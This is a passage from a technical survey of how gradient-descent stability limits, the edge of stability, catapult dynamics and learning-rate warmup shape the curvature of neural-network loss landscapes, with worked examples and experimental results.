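The result depends on μ not shrinking as networks grow. Wu, Wang and Su proved this for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. In their measurements on convolutional networks, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of weights rose more than a hundredfold. If the same total noise variance were spread evenly over all directions, most of it would fall on flat directions, and the limit would be far weaker. They also repeated the switching experiment with the deep image classifiers VGG-19 and ResNet-110 on the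 full CIFAR-10 dataset, and the loss again grew exponentially. Because their argument leaves out the effect of the average gradient, the limit is tightest for small batches.

For batches of one, Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a limit on the trace:

tr(H) ≤ 2/η

A short calculation shows where it comes from. Start with a random displacement δ whose n entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so its average squared length is n. A step on example i changes δ to δ − ηgᵢ(gᵢ·δ). The average squared length becomes

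n − 2η · mean(‖gᵢ‖²) + η² · mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴)

Under Wu and Su's definition of stability, this cannot exceed n, so η · mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴) ≤ 2 · mean(‖gᵢ‖²). Since mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴) is at least the square of mean(‖gᵢ‖²), it follows that mean(‖gᵢ‖²), which is the trace of H, is at most 2/η.

The choice of flatness measure therefore matters in practice. Minimum A has eigenvalues 10, 0, 0 and 0, and minimum B has eigenvalues 4, 4, 4 and 4. At η = 0.3 the limit 2/η is 6.7, so gradient descent can stay in B but not in A. At η = 0.15 the limit is 13.3, and gradient descent can stay in either. Single-example training cannot stay in B at that learning rate, because B's trace of 16 exceeds the limit. A's trace of 10 is below the limit, which is necessary for stability but not sufficient.

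The trace condition matters for runs that converge. Wu and Su note that a run can also wander at low loss without converging, and the weaker limit on the Frobenius norm is then relevant.

### What stability implies about the learned function

Rescaling can make any function's minimum sharp, but how flat it can make the minimum depends on the function. If the desired output in the two-weight model is c instead of 1, the minima satisfy ab = c and their sharpness a² + b² is at least 2|c|. Gradient descent can therefore settle only if |c| ≤ 1/η. At η = 0.5, for example, it has no stable minimum for a slope of 3, whatever the values of a and b. Low sharpness therefore guarantees a gentle slope in this model, but a function with a gentle slope can also have a sharp minimum.

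The same reasoning extends to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one input. Such a network computes a chain of straight segments, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. Mulayoff and colleagues proved in 2021 that, if the network fits its data exactly and gradient descent is stable there,

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

For a function made of straight segments, the left side is the sum of the changes in slope at the kinks, each multiplied by a weight g. The weight is large in the middle of the data and falls towards the edges, because a kink near an edge separates only a few examples from the rest and adds little to the curvature of the average loss. Larger learning rates therefore allow only functions with fewer or gentler kinks.

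*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to networks that do not fit their data exactly, with an extra term that grows with the training loss. It also showed why noisy labels are hard to fit exactly. If m evenly spaced inputs have labels that are pure noise, neighbouring labels typically differ by an amount that does not depend on m, over a distance of order 1/m, so the segments connecting them have slopes of order m. The slope changes by order m at nearly every example, so the total bending is of order m². Every exact fit therefore has a sharpness of at least order m², and gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate is of order 1/m² or smaller.

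Qiao and colleagues proved that, away from the edges of the data, stable solutions approach the true function with a squared error of order m^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for functions whose slope has bounded total change. Their proof assumes that training reaches a loss at least as low as that of the true function, which they observed in experiments but did not prove. A very large learning rate can break this assumption, because the stable networks may then be too smooth to represent the true function.

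The guarantee weakens as the input dimension d grows. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied inputs spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball. The gap between training and test loss still vanishes as the number of training examples m grows, but in the worst case no faster than m^(−2/(d+1)). Halving that bound takes 32 times as much data when d = 9 and 1,024 times as much when d = 19. For solutions that minimise the loss with weight decay, the corresponding rate is m^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

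The weakness lies at the edge of the ball, where a neuron whose kink lies there is active for very few examples, so it can have large weights and still add little to the average curvature. A high-dimensional ball has exponentially many separate caps in which to place such neurons. Liang and colleagues observed this when training on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. At a learning rate of η = 0.9, the sharpness hovered around the limit of 2.2, and each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the data. The network had learned the noise, and its squared error against the true function was 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the error was 0.055.

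Real data rarely fill a ball evenly, and a follow-up by Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, shows that the guarantee depends heavily on how the inputs are distributed. If the inputs lie on a few flat pieces of dimension k, the guaranteed rate depends on k instead of the full input dimension. The guarantee disappears if they all lie on the surface of a sphere, because a flat plane can separate any single point from the rest, so each example can have its own neuron. For any m such examples with labels between −D and D, some network with at most m neurons fits the labels exactly, with sharpness at most 1 + (D² + 2)/m. With 1,000 examples and labels of ±1, this bound is 1.003, so the solution is stable at almost any learning rate below 2, even if the labels are random. This resembles the case of 1,000 separate directions above, where averaging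 over the examples makes each one's contribution to the curvature small.

In experiments with 50 inputs, a network trained on inputs from a sphere memorised the noise and had an error of 1.02 against the true function, while one trained on inputs from 20 lines had an error of 0.07. Networks also took far longer to memorise images of handwritten digits than random Gaussian inputs. These results cover networks with one hidden layer, and they depend on the details of the architecture. For example, removing the adjustable thresholds from the hidden neurons restores a guarantee for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere.

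Stability can constrain the solution more when batches are small. Wu and Su analysed linear models whose coefficients are products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Stability under gradient descent limits only the largest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ², while stability under SGD with one example per step limits the sum of these values over all i, and hence the sum of the |βᵢ|. In an experiment with 300 examples and 1,000 coefficients, only three of them non-zero, raising the learning rate lowered the test error of SGD but barely changed that of gradient descent.

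Even a limit on the trace may not rule out solutions that generalise poorly. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, studied Gaussian inputs with as many examples as input dimensions, and labels that depend on only a few directions. They judge the earlier bounds inapplicable or too loose in this setting. They proved that exact fits generalise if their trace is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, label noise is low, and the network can represent the true function well. Stability alone would guarantee such a solution only if the learning rate were close to the largest at which some exact fit is stable.

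### Stability excludes minima but does not choose among the rest

At η = 0.5, every minimum (a, 1/a) of the two-weight model with a between 0.52 and 1.93 has sharpness below 4. Gradient descent can settle at any of them, and the stability condition does not favour the flattest, (1, 1). Which one it reaches depends on the starting point and the path of the run.

Real runs also show patterns that the condition does not explain. In Wu and Su's experiments with a ReLU network, the trace fell throughout SGD training, a drift that they attribute to the dynamics of the noise and not to stability. In the experiments of Wu, Ma and E, full-batch gradient descent ended close to the limit at every learning rate except the smallest. These are the average sharpnesses that they found on the clothing images:

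| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Sharpness of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The solutions with sharpness 0.4 are stable at every learning rate in the table, but gradient descent at 0.05 ended at a solution with sharpness 39.3. Wu, Ma and E suggested that sharp minima may greatly outnumber flat ones, so that an optimiser able to stay in either kind usually reaches a sharp one. Measurements during training point to a different explanation, because they show that sharpness rises until it reaches the limit and then stays close to it.

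## How training raises curvature to the limit and is held there

As a neural network trains and its loss falls, its sharpness tends to rise, which is called progressive sharpening. Jeremy Cohen, Simran Kaur and colleagues showed in 2021 that under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness typically rises until it reaches the stability limit, 2/η. It then hovers there for the rest of training, while the loss fluctuates over short stretches but still falls in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability. Existing theory could not explain it, because convergence proofs assumed that the sharpness stays below 2/η, and gradient descent diverges on a parabola with sharpness above that limit.

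### One cycle at the edge

In their later work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues follow one training run closely. They train a vision transformer (an image classifier built from attention layers) on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, using squared error as the loss. The learning rate is 0.01, so the limit is 200.

1. The sharpness climbs and passes 200 at about step 2,900.
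2. The weights now overshoot along the steepest direction, landing on alternate sides of the valley and a little further out each time. At a sharpness of 210, for example, each step multiplies the displacement by −1.1, so it grows 2.6-fold in ten steps.
3. The swings become so wide that the loss rises.
4. The sharpness drops quickly to below 200.
5. The swings shrink, the loss resumes its fall, and the sharpness starts to climb again.

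From about step 3,600, a second eigenvalue of the Hessian was also at the limit, and the weights oscillated along two directions at once. When there are several such oscillations, they affect one another, and the exact path of the weights is often chaotic.

A parabola accounts for every stage except the fourth, in which the sharpness drops just as the run is about to diverge. It cannot explain this drop because its curvature is the same everywhere.

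### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee found the missing piece in 2023 by keeping one more term in the approximation of the loss. They call the effect self-stabilisation. Let w̄ be the midpoint of the swings, u the steepest direction (a vector of length 1) and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is then

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

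where S is the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in weight space in which it rises fastest. The first term is the ordinary slope. The second pulls the weights back towards the valley floor and causes the overshooting, but it changes sign with x, so it cancels over a pair of swings. The third depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, and every step therefore includes a small move of ½ηx² times −∇S, towards lower sharpness.

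The third term arises because the loss at a distance x from the valley floor is about ½Sx² higher than on the floor, where S is the sharpness. Moving along the valley to a place where S is smaller reduces this extra loss, so the downhill direction points partly towards the wider part of the valley. The effect is negligible while x is small but quadruples each time x doubles, which is why the sharpness climbs slowly and falls abruptly.

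The two-weight model confirms the formula, since at a sharpness of 2/η the third-order term predicts the same average shrinkage of a² − b² as the exact update. In the earlier run from (2, 0.55) with η = 0.5, swings of 0.2 in the error ab − 1 reduced a² − b² by about 1% per step. That run had only one such episode because the loss has no slope along the curve of minima to move the weights back toward higher sharpness. In a real network, the loss can usually still fall, and reducing it usually raises the sharpness again, so the cycle repeats.

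### The central flow

The individual swings are hard to predict, but their average effect is not. Cohen and colleagues replace the zigzag by a smooth curve through its middle, the central flow. With one unstable direction, averaging the expansion above gives

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where t counts steps and σ² is the average of x². To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Along the flow it changes at the rate

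dS/dt = −η∇S·∇L − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

and setting this to zero gives

σ² = −2∇L·∇S / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures progressive sharpening and is positive when moving downhill raises the sharpness. If it is negative, the sharpness falls even without oscillation, and the weights leave the edge. Substituting σ² into the flow removes exactly the component of the downhill direction that would raise the sharpness, so the weights move along the boundary of the region where S ≤ 2/η.

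A made-up stretch of valley shows this in numbers. Take three weights x, y and z, a learning rate of 0.01, and

L = −y − z + ½Sx², with S = 100 + 1,000y

Increasing y or z lowers the loss at the same rate, but increasing y also narrows the valley. The sharpness reaches the limit of 200 at y = 0.1. From then on, σ² = 0.002, so the weights swing across the valley by about 0.045, and y stops increasing on average. Only z keeps increasing, so the loss on the valley floor falls by 0.01 per step instead of 0.02. The swings also keep the loss an average of ½ × 200 × 0.002 = 0.2 above its value on the floor.

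Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that the loss along the central flow never rises, so the upward jumps in a real loss curve come from the swings around that flow. They also prove that the loss falls no faster along the central flow than under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The central flow was tested on six small architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the sequence model Mamba, trained on photographs or a synthetic sorting task. In most runs the weights stayed close to the predicted curve, while gradient flow drifted away from them once the sharpness reached the limit. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings in each unstable direction. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, since σ² is calculated from the loss itself, not fitted to the run.

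The predictions are less accurate at large learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with non-smooth components such as ReLU. They are also often less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. The derivation is heuristic, and simulating the flow takes so much computation that nobody has checked the predictions on large networks.

Proofs exist for very small models. Gan considers a loss l that depends only on the product of two weights, and requires 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ to be positive at the minimum. If the learning rate is small and the run starts near a minimum slightly too sharp to be stable, gradient descent converges to a minimum whose sharpness is below 2/η by an amount roughly proportional to η. For cross-entropy with a target probability of 0.75, Gan's formula gives a gap of about 0.12η. The theorem doesn't cover squared error, whose third and fourth derivatives are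 zero. The two-weight run above settled at 3.8, noticeably further below its limit of 4.

### Small batches, adaptive step sizes and momentum

Most training uses small batches and an optimiser more elaborate than gradient descent. Each of these changes the limit or the kind of curvature it applies to.

With small batches, the relevant quantity appears to be batch sharpness, which is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano proposed in 2024 that this average, not the sharpness of the full loss, settles at 2/η, a regime they call the edge of stochastic stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) lists it among several versions of the rule. The two measures can differ greatly. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples, each with curvature 1 along its own direction, the sharpness of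 the full loss is 0.001, but the batch sharpness for single-example batches is 1. Batch sharpness therefore gives a largest stable learning rate of 2, and single-example training did become unstable at that rate.

Adaptive optimisers rescale each weight's gradient. RMSProp divides it by √ν, where ν is a running average of the squared gradient, and Adam also adds momentum. If P is the diagonal matrix of these square roots, the limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, the preconditioned sharpness. Oscillation lowers this eigenvalue by pushing the weights towards lower curvature, as before, and by producing large gradients, which raise ν and shorten the steps. The raw sharpness can therefore change while the preconditioned sharpness stays at the limit. RMSProp can reach the limit even on a parabola, where the curvature is constant, because ν shrinks along with the gradients until the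 steps are too long.

Cohen and colleagues analysed a simplified RMSProp in which all weights share one ν. At the edge, its actual step size η/√ν averages 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever learning rate η the user chose. The learning rate does affect how strongly the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. In the extreme case where ν depends only on the current gradient, every step has length η, so the weights bounce about η/2 to either side of the valley floor and σ² is about η²/4. A larger η therefore leads to flatter regions, where longer steps are stable. When they removed this push from the flow, training was faster at first but slower in the long run, because the weights moved into sharper regions.

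Momentum sums past gradients, weighting them 1, β, β² and so on from newest to oldest. At the edge, the gradient along the steep direction flips sign at every step, so the sum is 1 − β + β² − … = 1/(1 + β) times the latest gradient. This shortens the effective step in that direction and raises the limit to 2(1 + β)/η. Adam averages the gradients instead of summing them, which for β = 0.9 makes its steps ten times smaller and its limit ten times higher.

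| Optimiser, with β = 0.9 where it applies | Curvature | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sharpness | 2/η |
| Classical (heavy-ball) momentum | Sharpness | 3.8/η |
| Nesterov momentum | Sharpness | 1.36/η |
| RMSProp | Preconditioned sharpness | 2/η |
| Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | 38/η |

Nesterov momentum counts the latest gradient almost twice, hence its lower limit.

How closely curvature stays to the theoretical limit in real runs depends on the optimiser. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimisers and divided the measured curvature by the limit. The overall median ratio was 0.96 for Adam and 0.95 for heavy-ball momentum. For plain gradient descent, the median rose with the learning rate, from 0.90 through 1.13, 1.25 and 1.48 to 1.62. AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, reached a ratio of 21.

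Their explanation is that the limit assumes steps along the steepest direction, while actual steps point only partly that way. They propose using the curvature along the actual step instead, and the resulting ratio has medians of about 1 or less for every optimiser. But some of this agreement follows from how the ratio is defined, because it equals 1 exactly when a step leaves the loss unchanged. Any run whose loss fluctuates but falls only slowly will therefore have a ratio near 1.

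### Measurements on language models

Kalra and colleagues measure curvature in models too large for repeated Hessian calculations. They find the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which the optimiser's next update would increase the loss, and define critical sharpness as 2/η_c. The search doubles or halves the learning rate until it brackets η_c and then narrows the bracket, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

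On a quadratic loss, critical sharpness under gradient descent is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared gradient along each eigenvector. If 20% of the squared gradient lies along a direction of curvature 100 and the rest along flat directions, critical sharpness is 20. It can therefore rise without any change in curvature if the gradient turns towards high-curvature directions. The gradient turned this way in a small image classifier under full-batch training. The classifier's sharpness rose steadily, while its critical sharpness stayed almost constant at first and then jumped to the limit.

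Kalra and colleagues used AdamW (Adam with weight decay) to train language models of about 100 million weights, small enough to measure preconditioned sharpness directly. It stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant and rose again when the learning rate fell at the end of training. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern, somewhat below the limit. Weight decay of strength γ changes 2/η in the formula for the limit to 2/η − γ, a negligible difference at usual settings.

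Kalra and colleagues also measured critical sharpness in the published checkpoints of OLMo-2, which has 7 billion weights. It dropped quickly early on, then rose through the rest of the main training stage and through a second stage of 50 billion tokens. This is good evidence that progressive sharpening occurs at that scale, but it does not show that the model was at the edge of stability. They measured with batches about 60 times smaller than those used in training, which changes the limit, and they had to rebuild the optimiser's running averages because the originals were not available. OLMo-2's learning rate also fell for most of training, so the limit kept rising.

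### Which examples the edge favours

The push towards lower sharpness affects training examples differently. If ℓ is the loss on a group of examples, the push changes ℓ at the rate −½ησ²∇S·∇ℓ. The group's loss therefore falls if ∇S·∇ℓ is positive and rises if it is negative.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested this with a small network that learned to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 photographs. They let each run reach the edge and then split it in two. One branch continued unchanged, and in the other they halved the learning rate, which doubled the limit and took the run off the edge until its sharpness had caught up. They then compared the branches at equal values of learning rate times steps, for four groups of 50 images:

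- typical images of their class
- ambiguous images, whose nearest neighbours come from both classes
- correctly labelled images that the experimenters had pushed far from the class average
- typical images with the wrong label.

At the edge, the network learned the last two groups faster and the first two more slowly. The pattern also appeared with other architectures, optimisers and pairs of classes, but it weakened as the number of classes grew.

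Two further experiments suggest that a group benefits only if its gradient points along the steepest direction and stays large. When Kwag and colleagues pushed the images equally far but each in a random direction, the advantage largely disappeared. Under cross-entropy, where an example's gradient shrinks once the network classifies it confidently, only the mislabelled images still benefited. In the unaltered photographs, distance from the class average was moderately correlated with alignment to the steepest direction at the edge (0.39), but not before it (−0.11).

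Any benefit on new data seems to depend on which group dominates. For cats and dogs, the ambiguous images dominated, and the network at the edge better resisted small, deliberately misleading changes to them. When the experimenters pushed the outliers further out, the outliers dominated and the result reversed. Each of these last comparisons used a single random seed, so they are only suggestive.

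### Where the sharpening comes from

The central flow explains why the sharpness stops rising at the limit, but not why it rises in the first place. Two accounts from 2026 give conflicting explanations for the rise.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, argues that gradient descent itself forces curvature towards 2/η. Let d be one step, and r the curvature along it, suitably averaged from start to end. The step changes the loss by −‖d‖²/η + ½r‖d‖². Adding this up over a run gives an exact identity:

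weighted average of r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / E

where E is the sum of all the ‖d‖², and steps count in proportion to ‖d‖². Suppose η = 0.01 and the loss falls by 1 in total. The average is then 100 if E is 0.02, 190 if E is 0.2, and 199 if E is 2. The loss can only fall so far, so a run that keeps taking sizeable steps must spend them where the curvature is close to 200.

This argument depends on E continuing to grow, which need not happen. On a parabola with curvature 50, a run with the same learning rate converges: the steps shrink toward zero, E stays small, and the curvature remains 50. The identity still holds, but it doesn't require the curvature to rise. It implies that a run cannot keep moving indefinitely at low curvature, but it doesn't explain why curvature rises when a neural network is trained, instead of the run converging.

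In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee attribute the rise in sharpness to the model and the data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in batches of 4,096, using ten optimisers and learning rates spanning seven orders of magnitude. After they corrected for momentum's longer steps, sharpness followed nearly the same course under every optimiser until it neared that optimiser's limit. It first fell and then rose, along a curve that differed between architectures. At lower learning rates, for instance, heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum gave almost identical results and separated only at their different limits. At high learning rates, the limit was below the initial sharpness, and there was no progressive sharpening.

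The evidence favours Lee and Lee's explanation of the rise itself. Below the limit, gradient descent stays close to gradient flow, whose path does not depend on the learning rate η, so a pull towards 2/η cannot drive the sharpness up there. The two-weight model reproduces the fall and rise. Along the line a = b, the sharpness is 0.99 at (0.1, 0.1), 0.5 at (0.71, 0.71) and 2 at the minimum (1, 1). The rise occurs because fitting the example takes larger weights, which make the loss curve more sharply.

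Still, attributing the rise in sharpness to the model and the data doesn't explain how it happens, and nobody has yet derived it for realistic networks. In Kwag and colleagues' measurements, the steepest direction lined up almost completely with the gradient of the artificially displaced images while the sharpness was rising, so a small group of unusual examples may account for much of the increase.

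### What the learning rate determines

In the central flow for gradient descent, the learning rate η sets both how fast the weights move and the limit, 2/η, that curvature can exceed only briefly. A larger learning rate confines training to a smaller, flatter region but moves the weights through it faster. Cohen and colleagues find that the extra speed usually more than makes up for the less direct path.

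A long full-batch run at a constant learning rate η therefore ends with a sharpness of about 2/η. This explains why Wu, Ma and E found that the sharpness matched the limit at most learning rates. The exception was the smallest learning rate, where the runs may have fitted the data before the sharpness could reach the limit. If the learning rate falls during training, the limit rises and the sharpness can rise too, so the final sharpness also depends on the learning rate schedule.

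The learning rate alone does not determine which solution a run reaches. "Sharpness equals 2/η" is a single equation, so in a network with a billion weights it leaves almost a billion dimensions free. The starting point, the data and the architecture determine where on that boundary a run ends up. A lower limit also does not always change what the network computes. For example, the two-weight run from (2, 0.55) met its limit just by rebalancing its weights.

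## Steep regions early in training and the valleys that follow

Many networks pass through a steep part of the landscape in their first few hundred steps. The curvature there limits the usable step size. A run with small steps crosses the region slowly. With larger steps, the loss spikes and the run either fails or ends up in a flatter region. A different starting point, optimiser or learning rate schedule can make training take another route. Later, the landscape often resembles a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. This would explain why keeping the learning rate high for most of a run and lowering it at the end works well.

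### How curvature slows a run

Suppose a run must travel a distance of 1 along a valley floor with slope 0.1, between walls of curvature S. Each step of gradient descent covers 0.1η, where η is the learning rate, and η cannot exceed 2/S, so the crossing takes at least 5S steps. That is 50 steps if S is 10 and 5,000 if S is 1,000. The loss falls throughout in both cases, so this kind of bottleneck differs from a loss barrier, where the loss rises along the path.

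Most training runs follow a learning rate schedule fixed in advance, so the learning rate does not adjust when training reaches a steep region. If the sharpness there exceeds the stability limit, the loss climbs, and the run fails unless the curvature drops in time.

### Language models with almost no warmup

Large training runs usually begin with warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak over hundreds or thousands of steps. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut the warmup to 16 steps to see what it normally prevents. They trained language models of 93 million and 170 million weights with AdamW, in batches of 7.8 million tokens, at five peak learning rates from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁻⁷ (about 0.008). In every run the loss fell quickly at first, then stalled on a plateau around the end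 of the warmup. Higher peak rates produced taller spikes in the loss.

They then tracked the Hessian during the runs with a peak learning rate of 2⁻¹⁰. Its largest eigenvalues started high and fell steeply, and slices of the loss along a fixed random direction widened over the same period. These curves begin after the first update. The sharpness was extremely low at initialisation, and the first update raised it abruptly, moving the network into the steep region.

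Zhou and colleagues explain the plateaus with a bound on progress. If the curvature along a step is at most Λ, the step lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ½ηΛ)G

where G is the squared length of the gradient, in the optimiser's own units. At η = 1/Λ the guaranteed fall is 0.5G/Λ, at 1.9/Λ it is about 0.1G/Λ, and at 2/Λ it is zero. The bound does not prove that progress stops near the limit, but it no longer guarantees any. Once the region has flattened, the same learning rate is safe, which would explain why the trouble is confined to the start.

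If this is right, a higher peak learning rate should need a longer warmup, because curvature has further to fall before the peak rate is safe. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak rate as the rate rose from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸. It stayed at 1,024 steps when the rate doubled again to 2⁻⁷, so the proportionality holds only over a limited range.

Zhou and colleagues tested other explanations. Muon, an optimiser they consider much more stable than AdamW, produced the same spikes and plateaus. Runs with no warmup and much smaller batches had even larger spikes, almost from the first step, so gradient noise cannot replace warmup. The early fall in curvature also appeared in a GPT-2 model, with two other optimisers, and in models of up to 530 million weights.

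Zhou and colleagues plotted eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, but AdamW's stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, so one link in their argument is indirect. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, measured the preconditioned sharpness in small image classifiers trained with full-batch Adam. It started at around 10⁵ or 10⁶, depending on how the initial weights were scaled, and fell early in training. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, Adam's stability limit is 38/η, where η is the learning rate, or 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. A network that starts at 10⁶ is at about 26 times that limit and would need an initial learning rate below about 0.00004 for its first steps to be stable. These results support Zhou and colleagues' explanation, though they come from much smaller models.

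### The catapult

A run that starts above its stability limit sometimes recovers instead of diverging. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which every step of this recovery can be calculated. The model has two lists of n weights, u and v, and is trained on a single example with input 1 and desired output 0. Its output is f = (u·v)/√n and the loss is ½f². With n = 1, this is the earlier two-weight model with a different target.

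The curvature is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which equals the sharpness once the loss is zero. One step of gradient descent changes the output and the curvature as follows, with no approximation:

f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f
λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

Take n = 1,000, a start at f = 1 and λ = 2, and a learning rate of 1.2, for which the limit 2/η is 1.67. The equations then give:

| Step | Size of output f | Loss | Curvature λ |
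|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 21 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 36 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 15 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.23 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.22 |

1. At the start f²/n is only 0.001, so λ barely changes. Each step multiplies f by about −1.4 and nearly doubles the loss.
2. By step 6, f²/n has grown to 0.04. Since ηλ is below 4, the second equation now lowers the curvature noticeably at every step.
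3. Around step 8 the curvature reaches the limit, and the output begins to shrink.
4. As f shrinks, the curvature stops changing. The run converges to a minimum with curvature 1.22, well below the 2.00 at which it started.

Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. It is quick because f grows by a roughly constant factor per step and only has to reach order √n. The number of steps therefore grows with the logarithm of the width. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares the onset at η = 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, to a phase transition in physics because it becomes more abrupt as the network widens.

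The recovery fails if η exceeds 4/λ₀, because the factor ηλ − 4 is then positive and a growing output raises the curvature, which makes the output grow even faster. In this model, the curvature therefore hardly changes for learning rates below 2/λ₀, it drops for rates between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, and the run diverges for rates above 4/λ₀.

Experiments on a fully connected network and a deep image classifier agreed well with the first boundary, 2/λ₀. Early curvature was the same at every learning rate below it. At higher rates, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps while curvature fell below 2/η. Networks with ReLU units could train at rates of up to about 12/λ₀, three times the predicted upper boundary. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that a second mechanism, which depends on ReLU, also reduces curvature.

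After the catapult, an early spike in the loss, the landscape appears simple again. In one experiment, researchers took a network after ten training steps, made a linear approximation of it, whose curvature cannot change, and trained both further. The two reached matching accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the curvature at initialisation. The catapult thus moves the network to a flatter region early in training, and ordinary descent follows.

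These experiments used squared error, wide networks and SGD without momentum. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found a similar effect for logistic and exponential losses, with training again ending at flatter minima. That result covers only linear networks and requires conditions on how separable the two classes are.

### The break-even point

Other runs start below the limit and climb to it. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, described such runs with a simplified model. It assumes that curvature rises as the network learns, that the loss is a parabola along the steepest direction, and that instability along this direction pushes curvature back down. The break-even point is the first moment at which the run reaches the edge of instability. For batches of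 B examples from a large training set, it occurs when

(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/B = 1

where λ is the average curvature along the steepest direction and s is its standard deviation across examples. This is the earlier condition for staying in a minimum, applied to a moving point instead. If s happens to equal λ, the solution is λ = 2/(η(1 + 1/B)). At η = 0.1 this gives 10 for single examples, about 18 for batches of ten and almost 20 for large batches. A run with a higher learning rate or smaller batches therefore breaks even sooner, at a lower curvature.

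A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern. Its sharpness peaked at 26.27 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211.17 with 0.01, above the full-batch limits of 20 and 200. The peaks came early, at about 60% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 75% on a collection of film reviews.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also predicted that gradient noise would peak lower at higher learning rates, because noise and curvature are largest in the same directions. The noise in the dominant direction peaked at 0.68 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 3.30 with 0.01. Although smaller training batches make each update noisier, they also led to regions where gradients vary less between examples. Total noise, measured with a fixed batch size of 128, peaked at 5.56 for a network trained in batches of 10 and at 10.86 for one trained in batches of 100.

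Batch normalisation did not remove the need for a high learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, the dominant noise in a normalised network reached 12.05, compared with 3.30 in the unnormalised network at 0.01. This is evidence against the idea that normalisation smooths the landscape on its own.

Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the learning rate used early in training shapes the rest of the run. But their main comparisons are between runs with different learning rates throughout, so they cannot separate the effect of the early rate from that of the later rate. Sharpness, at least, does not stay at the level set by the early rate. In the language models that Kalra and colleagues measured, it rose again as soon as the learning rate fell.

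### Whether training must cross steep regions

Kalra and Barkeshli found that changing a network's starting point helps it avoid steep regions, so not every route to a good solution passes through one. Networks whose initial outputs are small, including standard transformers, start in flat regions where moving downhill increases sharpness. Networks with large initial outputs start in steep regions and move to flatter ones at first, even with tiny steps.

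Warmup affects these two kinds of network differently. If sharpness is already rising, it meets the falling stability limit, and the run goes through a series of small catapults for the rest of the warmup. If sharpness is falling, the run may have a few separate catapults, or none if the warmup is long enough for sharpness to fall on its own.

Warmup helped both kinds of network mainly by allowing a higher peak learning rate. Test accuracy under SGD depended mostly on that peak and very little on the length of the warmup. Some networks that started in flat regions reached their best accuracy with no warmup. Starting the warmup from the largest stable learning rate instead of zero saved up to half of the warmup steps, or nearly all of them if the peak was already stable.

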